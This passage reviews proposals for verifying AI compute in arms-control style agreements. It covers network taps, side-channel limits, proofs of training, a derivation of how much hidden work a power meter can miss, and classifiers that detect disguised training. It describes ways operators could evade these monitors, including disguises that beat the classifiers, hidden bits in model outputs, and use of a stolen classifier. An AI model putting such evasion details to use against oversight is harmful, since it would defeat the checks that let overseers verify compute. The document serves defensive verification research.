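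Each side needs some computers of its own that it trusts, but neither has to trust the other's. The only parts both must trust are simple ones they can inspect. For example, an optical splitter, which copies the signal in a cable, can be two glass fibres fused together, with no program to corrupt. Cankaya restricts shared trust to such parts because nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

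Even the auditing clusters need not be fully secure. A fast AI chip can repeat the computation without seeing the operator's declared answer, so a corrupted chip cannot simply copy it. A much simpler device then compares the two answers.

A check can fail in several ways. If the operator cannot produce the data for a hash, it fails the challenge. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, either the records are false or there was a technical fault. If the three clusters disagree, the check gives no result and the two sides have to investigate. Cankaya leaves the rules for such an investigation to future negotiators.

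A tap's record is digital, but the operator does not control the tap, so the record can contradict the operator's account, as a meter reading can. It doesn't show how hard the chips were working. Cankaya's analog sensors monitor for radio or sound signals that might bypass the taps, and do not measure computing. The draft would add an estimate of how busy the chips must have been, but refers to unpublished work for the details. Another optional check would fill the chips' memory with random data and then request parts of it back, to show that no room remained for a hidden model.

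### Limiting what secret work could send out

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents a design based on the idea that secret work is of little use to an operator that cannot get the results out. All traffic passes through an interlock, a gateway under the verifier's control, which records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier occasionally picks an output at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation, given the recorded inputs, would have predicted it well.

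Information theory can measure how well the permitted computation explains an output. AI models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If the permitted computation gives a token probability p, that token contains −log2(p) bits of unexplained information. A token with probability 1 can't hide any of a secret message, and one with probability 0.5 can hide one bit. An answer of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.99, could hide about 14.5 bits, which is less than two letters of ordinary computer text.

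The design therefore limits how much data undeclared work could send out, but does not directly prevent the work. It also depends on accurate prediction. AI models often choose tokens partly at random, so the operator would need to keep the random numbers the model used. The computation could be repeated in an enclosure controlled by either side. A *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could replace the enclosure, but such proofs are still slow. In a test Cankaya cites, one GPU took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a medium-sized language model over 2,048 tokens.

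Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang's preprint, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposes using zero-knowledge proofs to verify training. The operator commits to its model design, data and starting point before the run, and to intermediate results during it. When challenged, it proves that the planned computation leads to those results. Without an independent witness, however, an operator could invent a complete and consistent set of records for a run that never happened, so the proofs must also match a record of the traffic between servers.

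An auditor could get that record by installing its own tap or by using a network card already in the server, which would record the traffic and attest to its own firmware. Evidence from the tap depends on physical control of the device, while evidence from the card depends on a key inside it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the card easier to introduce but weaker against an attacker who can alter firmware or interfere with the supply chain. They would use cards at first and eventually require physical taps everywhere.

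They estimate an overhead of roughly 2–10% of training, mostly from forcing the chips to calculate in the same order each time so that the results match to the last digit. They expect a proof of concept to take about three years. It would not yet cover reinforcement learning, a common later stage of training, or models that use only some of their parts for each token, as many leading models do.

### Keeping data from bypassing the taps

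Network taps are useful only if nearly all communication goes through them. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) covers ways to close the other routes, such as radio signals and sound. The proposal would allow leaks of a few thousand bits a second, because stopping every leak would cost far more. At 5,000 bits a second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take over three years.

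A channel can carry at most B × log2(1 + S/N) bits a second, where B is the width of its frequency range in hertz, S is the signal strength and N is the noise strength. Metal enclosures reduce S, and transmitters that emit random noise increase N. To limit a channel a billion hertz wide to 1,000 bits a second, the verifier would have to keep the signal below a millionth of the noise. Sensors would also monitor for suspicious signals. The proposal came from a three-week research project, and its designers would want others to build and attack a prototype before anyone relied on it.

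Physical monitoring also helps protect signing keys. Aarne proposes linking attestations from the processors, GPUs and network chips with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check. If every component returned a correct attestation but a camera showed someone opening a server, the verifier would have reason to inspect the server and stop relying on its key. The cameras would not show what the chips were computing. Aarne notes that many of the technologies exist in some form, but that governments cannot require them by law or write them into an agreement without precise standards.

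### How a sensor becomes trustworthy

Operators worry that the sensors could be used for spying or sabotage, while verifiers worry that operators will tamper with them. To reassure both, Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides use the same simple, open sensor design and examine it together. The operator could then scan every sensor, take a random sample apart and watch the manufacture. The verifier could choose suppliers it trusts and seal each sensor in a case that shows if it has been opened.

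Even an accurate power meter would miss chips that drew power from a hidden cable or an unmetered backup generator. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting for both and comparing the power readings with the heat the cooling system removes. Cankaya would also have both sides occasionally test that the sensors behave as specified.

Inspections deter more when the operator cannot predict them. MIRI proposes that inspectors arrive unannounced, look at most of the equipment, X-ray some of it, and take a small random sample away to dismantle. Some parts could be set in clear resin containing reflective particles in a random pattern. Inspectors would record the original pattern so that they could easily spot a replacement part. MIRI is unsure whether even dismantling would reveal the best-hidden components. Guards and cameras therefore remain essential, and each side has to trust that the other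 has not bribed the guards.

### How operators keep their secrets

A detailed power reading may reveal what kind of work a company is doing, and a network tap handles its customers' messages and possibly its models. To protect this information, these designs usually keep the data on the operator's site and release only a very short result.

Baker and colleagues would have inspectors read power meters on site under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do with their instruments. The meters would have no internet connection. A trusted cluster needs stricter rules because it handles the code and data themselves. The verifier would run the computers, but the operator would control the room, block radio signals, and check that nobody carried out a storage device.

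Cankaya adds protection against hidden messages in the results. One of the operator's devices would receive each signal from the verifier's equipment and send it on at a slightly different time, which would destroy any message hidden in the timing. The verifier would get a copy to confirm that the operator had not changed the content. The verifier's equipment could still pass on one bit of information by failing on purpose, so the two sides would need to agree how many failures to tolerate.

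How much the verifier learns also depends on who or what examines the data. A fixed program can return just a yes or no, but the verifier has to foresee every test it might need. A human inspector can follow up on anything odd, but learns secrets in the process. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI system might eventually inspect the data and then have its memory wiped, though they do not know when such systems will be reliable enough.

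Another objection is that re-execution requires operators to store customers' messages, which some companies promise not to do. Baker and colleagues reply that operators could keep the messages for only a few days, or that large customers could store their own. They also consider exempting small customers, but concede that this would make the accounts less precise. They estimate that storing the messages adds only about 0.01% to the cost of processing them.

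### Objections about cost and retrofitting

Fitting a sensor to every AI chip would be a huge task, since NVIDIA alone shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, and it may also require redesigning the server. Baker and colleagues mention one sensor per rack as a cheaper option. They also point to the cost of replacing chips whose security features prove too weak. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

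Taps on the fastest connections between chips would be even harder to add, because the hardware for those connections is often proprietary or part of the chip package. Cankaya mostly avoids this problem by tapping the slower link between a group of chips and the outside world. This suits inference, where a group of a few hundred chips can work alone. Large training runs would need either a much bigger closed group or taps on the fast connections.

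Cankaya thinks that governments and companies will accept such a system only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. MIRI estimates that the enclosures, filters and noise transmitters for eight racks worth a total of $32 million would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1–0.5% of the hardware's value. This is below both limits, but it covers only parts and excludes the taps, guards and inspectors. Dismantling ten racks could also destroy $40 million of equipment each time.

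Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, yet the draft lists many components that nobody has built or tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says most such methods will probably need years of research, but that governments could often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Baker and colleagues expect methods outside the chip to work best early in an agreement, when a small amount of hidden computing is still tolerable. As developers learn to build capable models with less computing, the same measurement error could hide a more serious violation.

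| Design | Digital evidence | Physical evidence | What a mismatch would mean | What is unbuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting (Baker and colleagues) | Declared jobs, with samples re-executed | Power, active chip-hours and power patterns | Undeclared work, inefficient use of chips, or a wrong estimate of utilisation | Jointly vetted sensors, and reliable predictions of power from declared work |
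| Chip registry (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) | Registry of jobs, with samples run again | Chip count, power and restricted network links | A false entry, or permitted work that looks unfamiliar | A classifier that resists deception, and a data centre that both sides trust |
| Low-trust system (Cankaya) | The operator's stored data and explanatory list | Hashes from taps, and sensors for signals that bypass them | False or missing records, or a technical fault | Taps secure against states, the auditing room, and the estimate of how busy the chips were |
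| Limit on unexplained outputs (*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*) | A permitted computation that predicts the outputs | Traffic recorded at the verifier's interlock | Hidden information in the outputs, or a poor prediction | A prototype |
| Proofs of training (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Committed training plan and intermediate results | Traffic between servers, recorded by an auditor's tap | A run that departed from the plan, or results that do not repeat exactly | The proof system, and coverage of other kinds of training |
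| Verifiable data centre (Aarne) | Attestations from all components | Cameras and access controls | Possible tampering with a server or its key | Common standards, and a system covering a whole site |

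## A derivation of how much hidden computation a power reading allows

Kimpson, Baker (who also led the six-layer design) and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much work an operator could hide from a power meter because the energy per operation varies. They define β as the largest amount of undeclared work that a power reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of all the work the chip could have done in the same period. A β of 0 would mean that the reading exposes any hidden work, while a β of 1 means that the operator could have hidden as much work as the whole chip can do in that period.

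### Why one power reading fits many workloads

The starting point is a simple model of a chip's power:

P = rF + P0

P is the power in watts, F is the operations per second, and r is the energy per operation. P0 is the overhead, the power the chip draws even when idle. Engineers give r in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule, so a trillion operations per second at 1 pJ each take one watt.

Suppose the meter reads 300 W and the verifier somehow knows that the overhead is 80 W. The other 220 W could power 200 trillion operations a second at 1.10 pJ each, or 100 trillion at 2.19 pJ each. Kimpson and colleagues measured both of these energies per operation on an NVIDIA A100, an accelerator from 2020, using the same 16-bit number format. A verifier with only the meter therefore couldn't determine the amount of work to within a factor of two.

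The costs differ because of how a chip uses electricity. Its transistors switch on and off, and each switch charges or discharges a little of the chip's wiring. The power this takes is αCV²f, where f is the clock speed in cycles per second, V is the supply voltage, C is the capacitance of the circuits (the charge they hold per volt), and α is the share of the circuits that switch in a cycle. If the chip completes N operations per cycle, then F = Nf, and dividing the power by F gives

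r = αCV² / N

The clock speed cancels out but still matters indirectly, because a faster clock generally needs a higher voltage. The table lists four things that change r and gives, for each, the ratio of the highest energy use to the lowest on the A100.

| What changes | Effect on the chip | Highest cost ÷ lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Longer numbers need more circuitry per operation | 13.5 |
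| Data values | Bits that change more often make more transistors switch | 1.88 |
| Memory use | Fetching data from further away uses more circuits | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage | Energy rises with the square of the voltage | About 1.5 (an estimate) |

To get the first three ratios, Kimpson and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication with 60 combinations of number format, data and memory arrangement. Energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ per operation.

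The effect of data values on power draw is well established. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes an earlier test in which an A100 drew 67% more power multiplying random numbers than multiplying fixed ones. In another series of tests, power draw changed by almost 40%. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) suggests that random inputs take more power because more bits flip from one cycle to the next.

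Memory use made little difference in the A100 tests because the chip performed many operations on each piece of data it fetched. Kimpson and colleagues expect a larger effect for work that spends most of its time waiting for memory. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured where the energy goes on a B200, a much newer NVIDIA chip. In a large matrix multiplication, moving data took 17.9% of the energy but added no time, because the chip fetched data while calculating. A rewritten program for the same multiplication lowered that share to 12.6% and used about 5.5% less energy in total. An operator could therefore do the same work with less electricity just by improving its software.

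The operator can also influence the voltage by choosing the clock speed. According to *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026), NVIDIA and AMD let users set the clock speed within normal limits, but not the voltage itself. In tests for *GreenLLM* (2025), a chip used the least energy to process users' prompts at around 0.9 to 1.0 gigahertz, and its energy use rose at lower and higher speeds.

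Kimpson and colleagues could not test this effect because the computing platform they used did not let them set the clock. Their ratio of 1.5 assumes the voltage varies by about 10% on either side of its normal value, since (1.1 / 0.9)² is about 1.5.

### From an energy reading to a bound

Over a fixed period, the meter gives the total energy E. If the chip performs D declared operations and H hidden ones, then

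E = dD + cH + E0

where d is the energy per declared operation, c is the energy per hidden operation, and E0 is the overhead energy for the period. The verifier knows E from the meter and D from the declaration, and knows only a range for each of the other costs.

An honest operator might have used as much as d_max × D + E0_max, so a verifier that raised an alarm below this level would sometimes accuse an honest operator. But the declared work might really have needed only d_min × D + E0_min. The operator could spend the difference on hidden work:

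c_min × H ≤ (d_max − d_min) × D + (E0_max − E0_min)

Let M be the most operations the chip could perform in the period in the declared number format, and let h = D / M be the declared utilisation. Dividing both sides by c_min × M gives

H / M ≤ sh + b

with

s = (d_max − d_min) / c_min

b = (E0_max − E0_min) / (c_min × M)

The term s is the number of hidden operations that the uncertainty about one declared operation's energy could conceal. More declared work can conceal more hidden work, so s is multiplied by h. The term b is the hidden work, as a fraction of the chip's capacity, that the uncertainty about the overhead could conceal. It doesn't depend on how much work the operator declares.

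Hidden work needs time as well as energy. If the declared work occupies the chip at full speed for a fraction h of the period, only 1 − h is left. In that time, the operator might use a different number format that runs γ times as fast, so the hidden work can be at most (1 − h)γ. Both limits apply, and the smaller one sets the bound:

β(h) = min[sh + b, (1 − h)γ]

At low utilisation, the hidden work is limited by the energy that the declared work can plausibly explain. At high utilisation it is limited by the time left on the chip. The operator chooses what to declare, so a cautious verifier should use the worst case, where the two limits are equal:

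h* = (γ − b) / (s + γ)

β* = γ(s + b) / (s + γ)

These formulas hold as long as b is smaller than γ. They assume that each hidden operation adds at least c_min to the energy, but energy doesn't have to follow the same straight line for every program. They also assume that the declared number of operations is right, which the verifier would check by re-executing samples.

### The worst case on an A100

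Kimpson and colleagues consider declared work in a 16-bit format and hidden work in an 8-bit format, which uses the least energy per operation of any arithmetic the A100 offers. The declared work uses between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation.

To find the overhead, they measured the chip without any work running, in several states. A cold chip drew as little as 62.9 W, and one that had just finished a heavy job drew up to 96.2 W. They widened this range by 5% at each end to allow for measurement error, which gave 59.8 to 101.0 W, a difference of 41.2 W.

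To find how much energy hidden work uses, they added increasing amounts of 8-bit work to a fixed ten-second period and measured the increase in energy use. Each extra operation took about 0.53 pJ, with a lower confidence limit of 0.51 pJ, which they used in the bound. Dividing the total energy by the number of operations would have given about 0.79 pJ, because the total includes overhead energy that the chip uses anyway. Using that figure would have reduced the worst case to about 0.92 and made the meter seem more useful than it is.

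NVIDIA gives the A100's maximum speed as 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 624 trillion 8-bit operations, so γ is 2. With these figures:

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26

h* = (2 − 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 0.42

β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

At 42% utilisation, the operator declares about 131 trillion operations a second. An honest operator might need roughly 390 W for this at the highest energy per operation and overhead, but only about 205 W at the lowest. The remaining 185 W could power about 360 trillion hidden 8-bit operations a second. This is more than the 312 trillion that the chip can do in the declared format, so β can exceed 1. The 8-bit operations run twice as fast as those in the declared format, so they would fit into the remaining 58% of the time.

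A declaration near the worst point would not look suspicious. At the example figures given earlier, the formula gives a β of about 1.11 for training at 40% utilisation and 0.69 for inference at 20%. The operator that declared 20% but ran its chips at 40% was hiding work equal to a fifth of its capacity. If its chips had the same energy characteristics as the A100, their power readings could not have ruled this out.

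The model may overestimate how much hidden computation is possible because it treats all the time not needed for declared work as free. A hidden job might not be able to use all the short gaps in which a chip waits for data.

In a matched-energy test on an A100, undeclared work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity raised no alarm, so Kimpson and colleagues place the true worst case between 0.41 and 1.16. The upper figure assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as little energy as possible at the same time, which may be impossible on a real chip. It also assumes NVIDIA's published maximum speeds. The researchers' own programs reached only 247 trillion 16-bit and 308 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and using those speeds lowers the upper figure to 0.91.

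Newer chips could make the problem worse because they offer even faster formats. On one Blackwell card, the official speed for 4-bit arithmetic is twice that for 8-bit, according to *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026). If hidden 4-bit work raised γ to 4 and nothing else changed, β* would be about 1.56. Energy use would change too, so this figure only suggests the direction of the effect. The hidden work would also have to tolerate 4-bit precision.

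### What digital evidence adds

The 1.16 figure depends on some digital evidence, because it assumes that the verifier has confirmed the number format of the declared work. Format has by far the largest effect on the energy per operation. If the verifier had only a meter, the declared work could use anything from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ per operation, and it could conceal almost any job that fitted into the remaining time.

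Kimpson and colleagues then work out how far more evidence and narrower assumptions would lower the bound.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | What changes in the formula | Worst case, β* |
|---|---|---|
| Power and the declared number format | Starting point | 1.16 |
| Re-execution, but clock speed unknown | Declared cost stays uncertain because of the voltage | About 1 |
| Re-execution, with clock speed and memory use known | Uncertainty about declared cost falls to an assumed 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
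| The same, and hidden work costs at least as much as two tested AI workloads | Lowest hidden cost rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The same, and the chip was in use throughout | Uncertainty about overhead falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

Re-execution uses the actual data of the declared work, so the verifier only has to allow for the difference in energy use between its own chips and the operator's, rather than for every possible set of data values. If this difference is 0.05 pJ per operation, s falls from 2.14 to about 0.10 and the worst case falls to 0.34.

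The 0.05 pJ is an assumption, though a plausible one for chips of the same model. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2–3%, which would give a worst case of 0.29 to 0.32. For a chip from a different manufacturer, they consider a difference of 0.2 pJ, which raises the worst case to about 0.54. A verifier that adapts the work to hardware it trusts more would therefore get a less precise energy estimate.

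The verifier also needs to run the same program as the operator. Suppose an operator declared standard software but secretly used a version that needed 5.5% less energy, the saving Liu and colleagues achieved on the B200. On the A100, the same percentage saving would be 0.06 to 0.12 pJ per operation, and the worst case would be about 0.36 to 0.44 pJ. Liu and colleagues were trying to make the chip faster, so an honest operator would also have good reason to make the same improvement.

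All these results assume that the verifier knows the operator's clock speed. The verifier measures the energy of the declared work at its own clock speed, but the operator may have run the work more slowly, at a lower voltage. The work would then have used less energy than the verifier expects, and the operator could use the difference for hidden work. For example, if the verifier measures 2.19 pJ per operation and a lower voltage reduces this by a factor of 1.5, the operator used only 1.46 pJ. Putting the difference of 0.73 pJ into the formula gives a worst case of 0.98.

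Unless the clock speed is known, re-execution leaves the bound near 1, hardly better than checking the number format. This is probably the most important result for designers of such a system, because re-execution is central to several of the proposals, and its value for interpreting a power reading depends on the clock speed, which the power meter doesn't measure.

### Ways to learn the clock speed

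Kimpson and colleagues suggest three remedies: the chip could attest its own clock telemetry, the site could lock the clock at a fixed speed, or an outside sensor could read the speed from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. They consider none of these deployable today.

Attested clock telemetry would fit most easily into existing designs, since chips already report their clock speed. But the reading would need the protections that Rahman and Tajdari describe and a signing key that had not been stolen.

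Locking the clock would avoid the need for continuous readings, but the verifier would still have to confirm that the lock was in place. The platform used for the A100 tests prevented its users from setting the clock, so such restrictions already exist. In a monitored data centre, however, the operator could normally lift them.

An antenna next to the rack might measure clock speed without relying on the speed the chip reports. A circuit that switches at a given frequency emits signals at that frequency and its multiples, and researchers have measured magnetic emissions from a GPU's power circuits. Nobody has yet shown that a verifier could use such emissions to read the clock speed reliably in a full rack, where many chips emit signals at once.

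Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier could also work out the voltage from the clock speed, because each chip has a table linking the two. Results from Liu and colleagues suggest it may be less simple. They found that voltage changes little at low clock speeds but rises steeply near the maximum, so a small error in the clock reading would matter much more there. On another NVIDIA card, the RTX PRO 6000, the relationship between clock speed and voltage changed with temperature, so a verifier might also need to know the temperature. The B200 also contains two pieces of silicon, which can run at different speeds.

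The same research shows how much a verifier could gain from knowing the chip's voltage and how much data it moved. With this information, Liu and colleagues predicted the energy use of programs on the B200 with an average error of 0.69%. Assuming a fixed energy per operation instead gave an average error of 5.9% and a maximum error of 25%. But they tested ordinary programs at close to the chip's power limit, and nobody was trying to mislead them. Their data-movement figures also came from the chip's performance counters, which NVIDIA turns off in full confidential mode.

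### Assumptions about the hidden work

The two lowest figures, 0.071 and 0.059, depend on assumptions about what the operator is hiding and about the state of its chip. The operator never declared the hidden work, so the verifier cannot re-execute it to check how much energy it uses.

The 0.51 pJ figure comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful, so Kimpson and colleagues also measured a layer of a real language model, Pythia-6.9B, as it processed ordinary text. They ran the layer mostly in the 8-bit format and tested two configurations, which used 2.54 and 3.21 pJ per additional operation. If hidden work uses at least 2.53 pJ per operation, the lower confidence limit, the same spare energy is enough for only about a fifth as many operations, and the worst case falls from 0.34 to 0.071.

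This case is reasonable to consider, but Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that all useful work draws this much power. An operator with a more efficient program could hide more than 0.071, and the verifier could not directly detect this. The assumption makes a large difference for the operator that declares 20% utilisation and hides another 20%. Re-execution at a known clock speed would still leave room for 0.28 of the chip's capacity, so the hidden work would fit. If hidden work draws the higher power, the limit would be about 0.06 and the meter should expose it.

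The reduction to 0.059 comes from ruling out the overhead of a cold chip. A chip working throughout the period, with its data in memory, would not have an overhead as low as 62.9 W. When Kimpson and colleagues exclude such readings, the uncertainty about the overhead falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W.

Even then, about 70% of the remaining bound comes from the overhead. If a trusted instrument on site measured the overhead directly, only the instrument's error would remain, and the worst case would fall to 0.030. At this stage, measuring the overhead better would help the verifier more than improving re-execution further.

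One could also assume that the operator wants to hide the training of a leading AI model. Kimpson and colleagues argue that this training would almost certainly use a 16-bit format, because 8-bit integer arithmetic is impractical for training such a model. Hidden work in a 16-bit format uses at least 0.76 pJ per operation and has no speed advantage, so γ is 1. The worst case is then 0.66 when the verifier has checked only the declared number format, or 0.23 with re-execution at a known clock speed. These figures would not cover hidden inference, which can often run in an 8-bit format.

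### How far the figures apply

The formula is general, but the measurements come from one GPU model, with one driver version, in one cluster. The clock speed stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz during the main tests. An operator that could choose a different speed might have a wider range of energy use available, so even 1.16 may be too low as a worst case for the A100. If a lower voltage reduced the minimum declared energy use by a factor of 1.5, to 0.73 pJ, and nothing else changed, β* would be about 1.28.

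The energy readings came from the chip's own counter. This is acceptable in a laboratory, but a verifier would need an off-chip sensor. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for the A100's energy counter, so Kimpson and colleagues used the 5% tolerance documented for much older chips.

Some independent evidence supports that choice. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, compared the power readings of more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs with an external meter and found errors of about 5%. They also found that the A100 and H100 sample their power only 25% of the time. On an A100, readings for the same short program ranged from 80 to 200 W, depending on which part of the run the chip sampled. It isn't clear whether the energy counter has the same gaps. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the risk by running a steady load for about 1.5 seconds in each of the main measurements, but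 a quickly changing load could give less reliable results.

Replacing the counter with a meter on the power supply would solve the problem of trust, but the meter would also record power-conversion losses and the power used for cooling, which make the overhead harder to estimate. Doubling the uncertainty about the overhead would raise the basic worst case only from 1.16 to about 1.28, but it would raise the worst case with re-execution at a known clock speed from 0.34 to about 0.59.

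There is also no bound yet for a whole site. A verifier cannot multiply the result for one A100 by the number of chips, because the operator decides how to divide the declared work among them and which number formats each one uses. The chips also share cooling and power equipment. Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to calculate a bound under these conditions.

The calculation uses only the total energy and ignores the pattern of power use over time. If the energy used per operation and the overhead could change freely from moment to moment, this pattern would add no information about the amount of work. Real chips cannot change their power so freely, so a better model might use the pattern to lower the bound. The pattern can also help a verifier recognise the type of work, as in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), which looks for signs of training in a site's electricity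 use but does not estimate the amount of computing.

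## Laboratory tests of chip counters and external probes

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether software can recognize when a GPU is training a model by how the GPU's activity changes over time. Rahman and Tajdari used readings that the chip reports about itself. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a type of current probe that a verifier could own.

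### Recognising training from the chip's own counters

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine counters: power, temperature, memory use, how busy the processor and memory are, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the rest of the server. They collected 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that they had disguised. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining.

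In a separate test, 101 of 286 configurations that involved no training had the same ratio of arithmetic to data movement as training, so a simple rule about the type of arithmetic would not have been enough to identify training. The classifier therefore uses how the readings change over 30 seconds, for example whether power rises and falls at regular intervals. It computes 166 figures for each 30-second window and takes a vote among 400 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions.

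The classifier was 98.2% accurate on runs that were not used to build it. It labelled 3.06% of the half-minute windows without training as training. A day contains 2,880 such windows, so at that rate a chip that only served customers would set off about 88 false alarms a day, and a thousand such chips about 88,000. The verifier could require several alarms in a row, but this would help little if most of the false alarms came from one unusual program, which would keep setting them off. It could also raise the threshold for an alarm, but it would then miss more training.

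When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was right over 99% of the time. However, the other eight had run many of the same programs, so this mainly tested the classifier on new chips, not new programs. When it was trained on a single consumer GPU, it was much less reliable, and its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%.

The disguised runs belonged to 20 families. To estimate how well the classifier would detect an unforeseen disguise, Rahman and Tajdari left out one family at a time, trained on the rest, and tested on the missing one. Detection averaged 95.2% across 18 of the families. The researchers designed the other two with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, and detection was 87% for one and 43% for the other, which lowers the overall average to 92.2%. Detection was also low, at 59%, for one of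 the simpler disguises, which was designed without that knowledge.

The classifier caught every run in a family once it was trained on examples from that family. The earlier version, without those examples, caught as few as 6% of the runs designed to evade it. An operator with a stolen copy of the classifier might therefore train undetected until the verifier obtained examples. This is a reason to keep the classifier secret, even if both sides can inspect the sensor that feeds it.

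All these results assume that the readings are genuine, and in the most secure modes there may be no readings at all. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) showed that power and temperature readings can reveal details of a model. NVIDIA replied that users should disable telemetry in security-sensitive modes such as confidential computing.

### Why a weight update shows up in the supply current

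A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes some data. In the backward pass, the program works out how to change each of the model's internal numbers, or weights, to improve the result. In the weight update, it makes these changes. Inference has only the forward pass.

The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training needs roughly three times as much as inference on the same text. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator can spread this extra energy use over time but cannot avoid it. This is true for a given amount of text, but a power meter doesn't measure how much text the chip has processed, so the extra energy alone isn't enough to identify training.

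The weight update leaves a more specific trace, a dip in the chip's current that recurs with every update. The forward and backward passes consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which keep the arithmetic circuits busy. During the update, the chip fetches each weight and its change, does a few operations, and stores the result. Memory can't deliver the numbers fast enough to keep the arithmetic circuits busy, so fewer transistors switch and the chip draws less current.

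Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 and sampled the current about 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time. They made 930 recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and 680 recordings of disguised training. Their classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. It was 97% accurate on ordinary recordings of models that were not in its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common class.

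Such a fast probe may be unnecessary. Almost all the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz, and accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples a second, less than the rate used for CD audio. Slower, cheaper electronics might therefore be enough, and they would produce far less data to store and protect.

The table gives detection rates for four disguises, labelled A to D. The ranges are 95% intervals that reflect how much the results varied between the 17 models.

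| Recordings tested | Classifier trained on ordinary work only | Also trained on the other three disguises | Trained on all four, tested on unfamiliar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Disguise A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Disguise B | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Disguise C | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Disguise D | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Disguise D, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

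The classifier summarises the whole five seconds, so it can miss a brief event. The added rule searches the recording for a short, deep dip with the frequencies typical of a weight update. Gargiulo and Kulp set its threshold so that it raised no new false alarms on their ordinary recordings. When they set the threshold on some of those recordings and tested it on the rest, false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points in one test and 2.5 in another. They devised the rule after seeing which disguise got past the classifier, so the 98% doesn't show how well the rule would work against an operator who knew about it.

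Disguising the training slowed it by 28% to 69% on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures, so the same job would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. An operator with plenty of spare chips might accept the delay, but there would be more hours of hidden work to detect through compute accounting.

A more basic weakness is that, for inference, Gargiulo and Kulp only recorded models reading a prompt, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. A chatbot also writes its answer one token at a time, and Rahman and Tajdari note that memory limits the speed of this stage, as it does in a weight update. Real customer traffic might therefore produce quiet periods that look like weight updates. Until someone tests this, the false alarm rate for a working chatbot service will remain unknown.

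### Which channel works better

The detection rates alone don't show whether chip counters or external probes work better. For the hardest disguises, the rates are 43% with Rahman and Tajdari's counters and 48–88% with Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, or at least 98% with the added rule. But the two teams used different chips, models and disguises, so the difference may not come from the sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp also compare their results with an on-chip average of 98.2% against unseen disguises, but 98.2% is Rahman and Tajdari's overall accuracy, and their average against unseen disguises is 92.2%.

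Gargiulo and Kulp think the probe's speed makes evasion harder. This seems plausible, because a reading once a second would blur a dip lasting a fraction of a second. The better argument for the probe is that its readings don't pass through the operator's software, which can alter them only by changing what the chip does.

The probe responds only to changes in current, not to its steady level, so it cannot measure the chip's power in watts. A verifier that wanted both to recognise training and to estimate the amount of computing would need a second instrument.

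### One computer measured both ways

Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether the power their GPU reported agreed with an outside meter. They connected a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 graphics card to a smart plug, ran 49 workloads, and collected 13,571 pairs of readings. For the 13 ordinary workloads, including an idle one, the relationship was

power at the plug ≈ 0.97 × power reported by the GPU + 76 W

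The factor of 0.97 means that power at the plug rose by almost one watt for each extra watt the GPU reported. The 76 W went mainly to the rest of the computer. The formula's typical error was 38 W.

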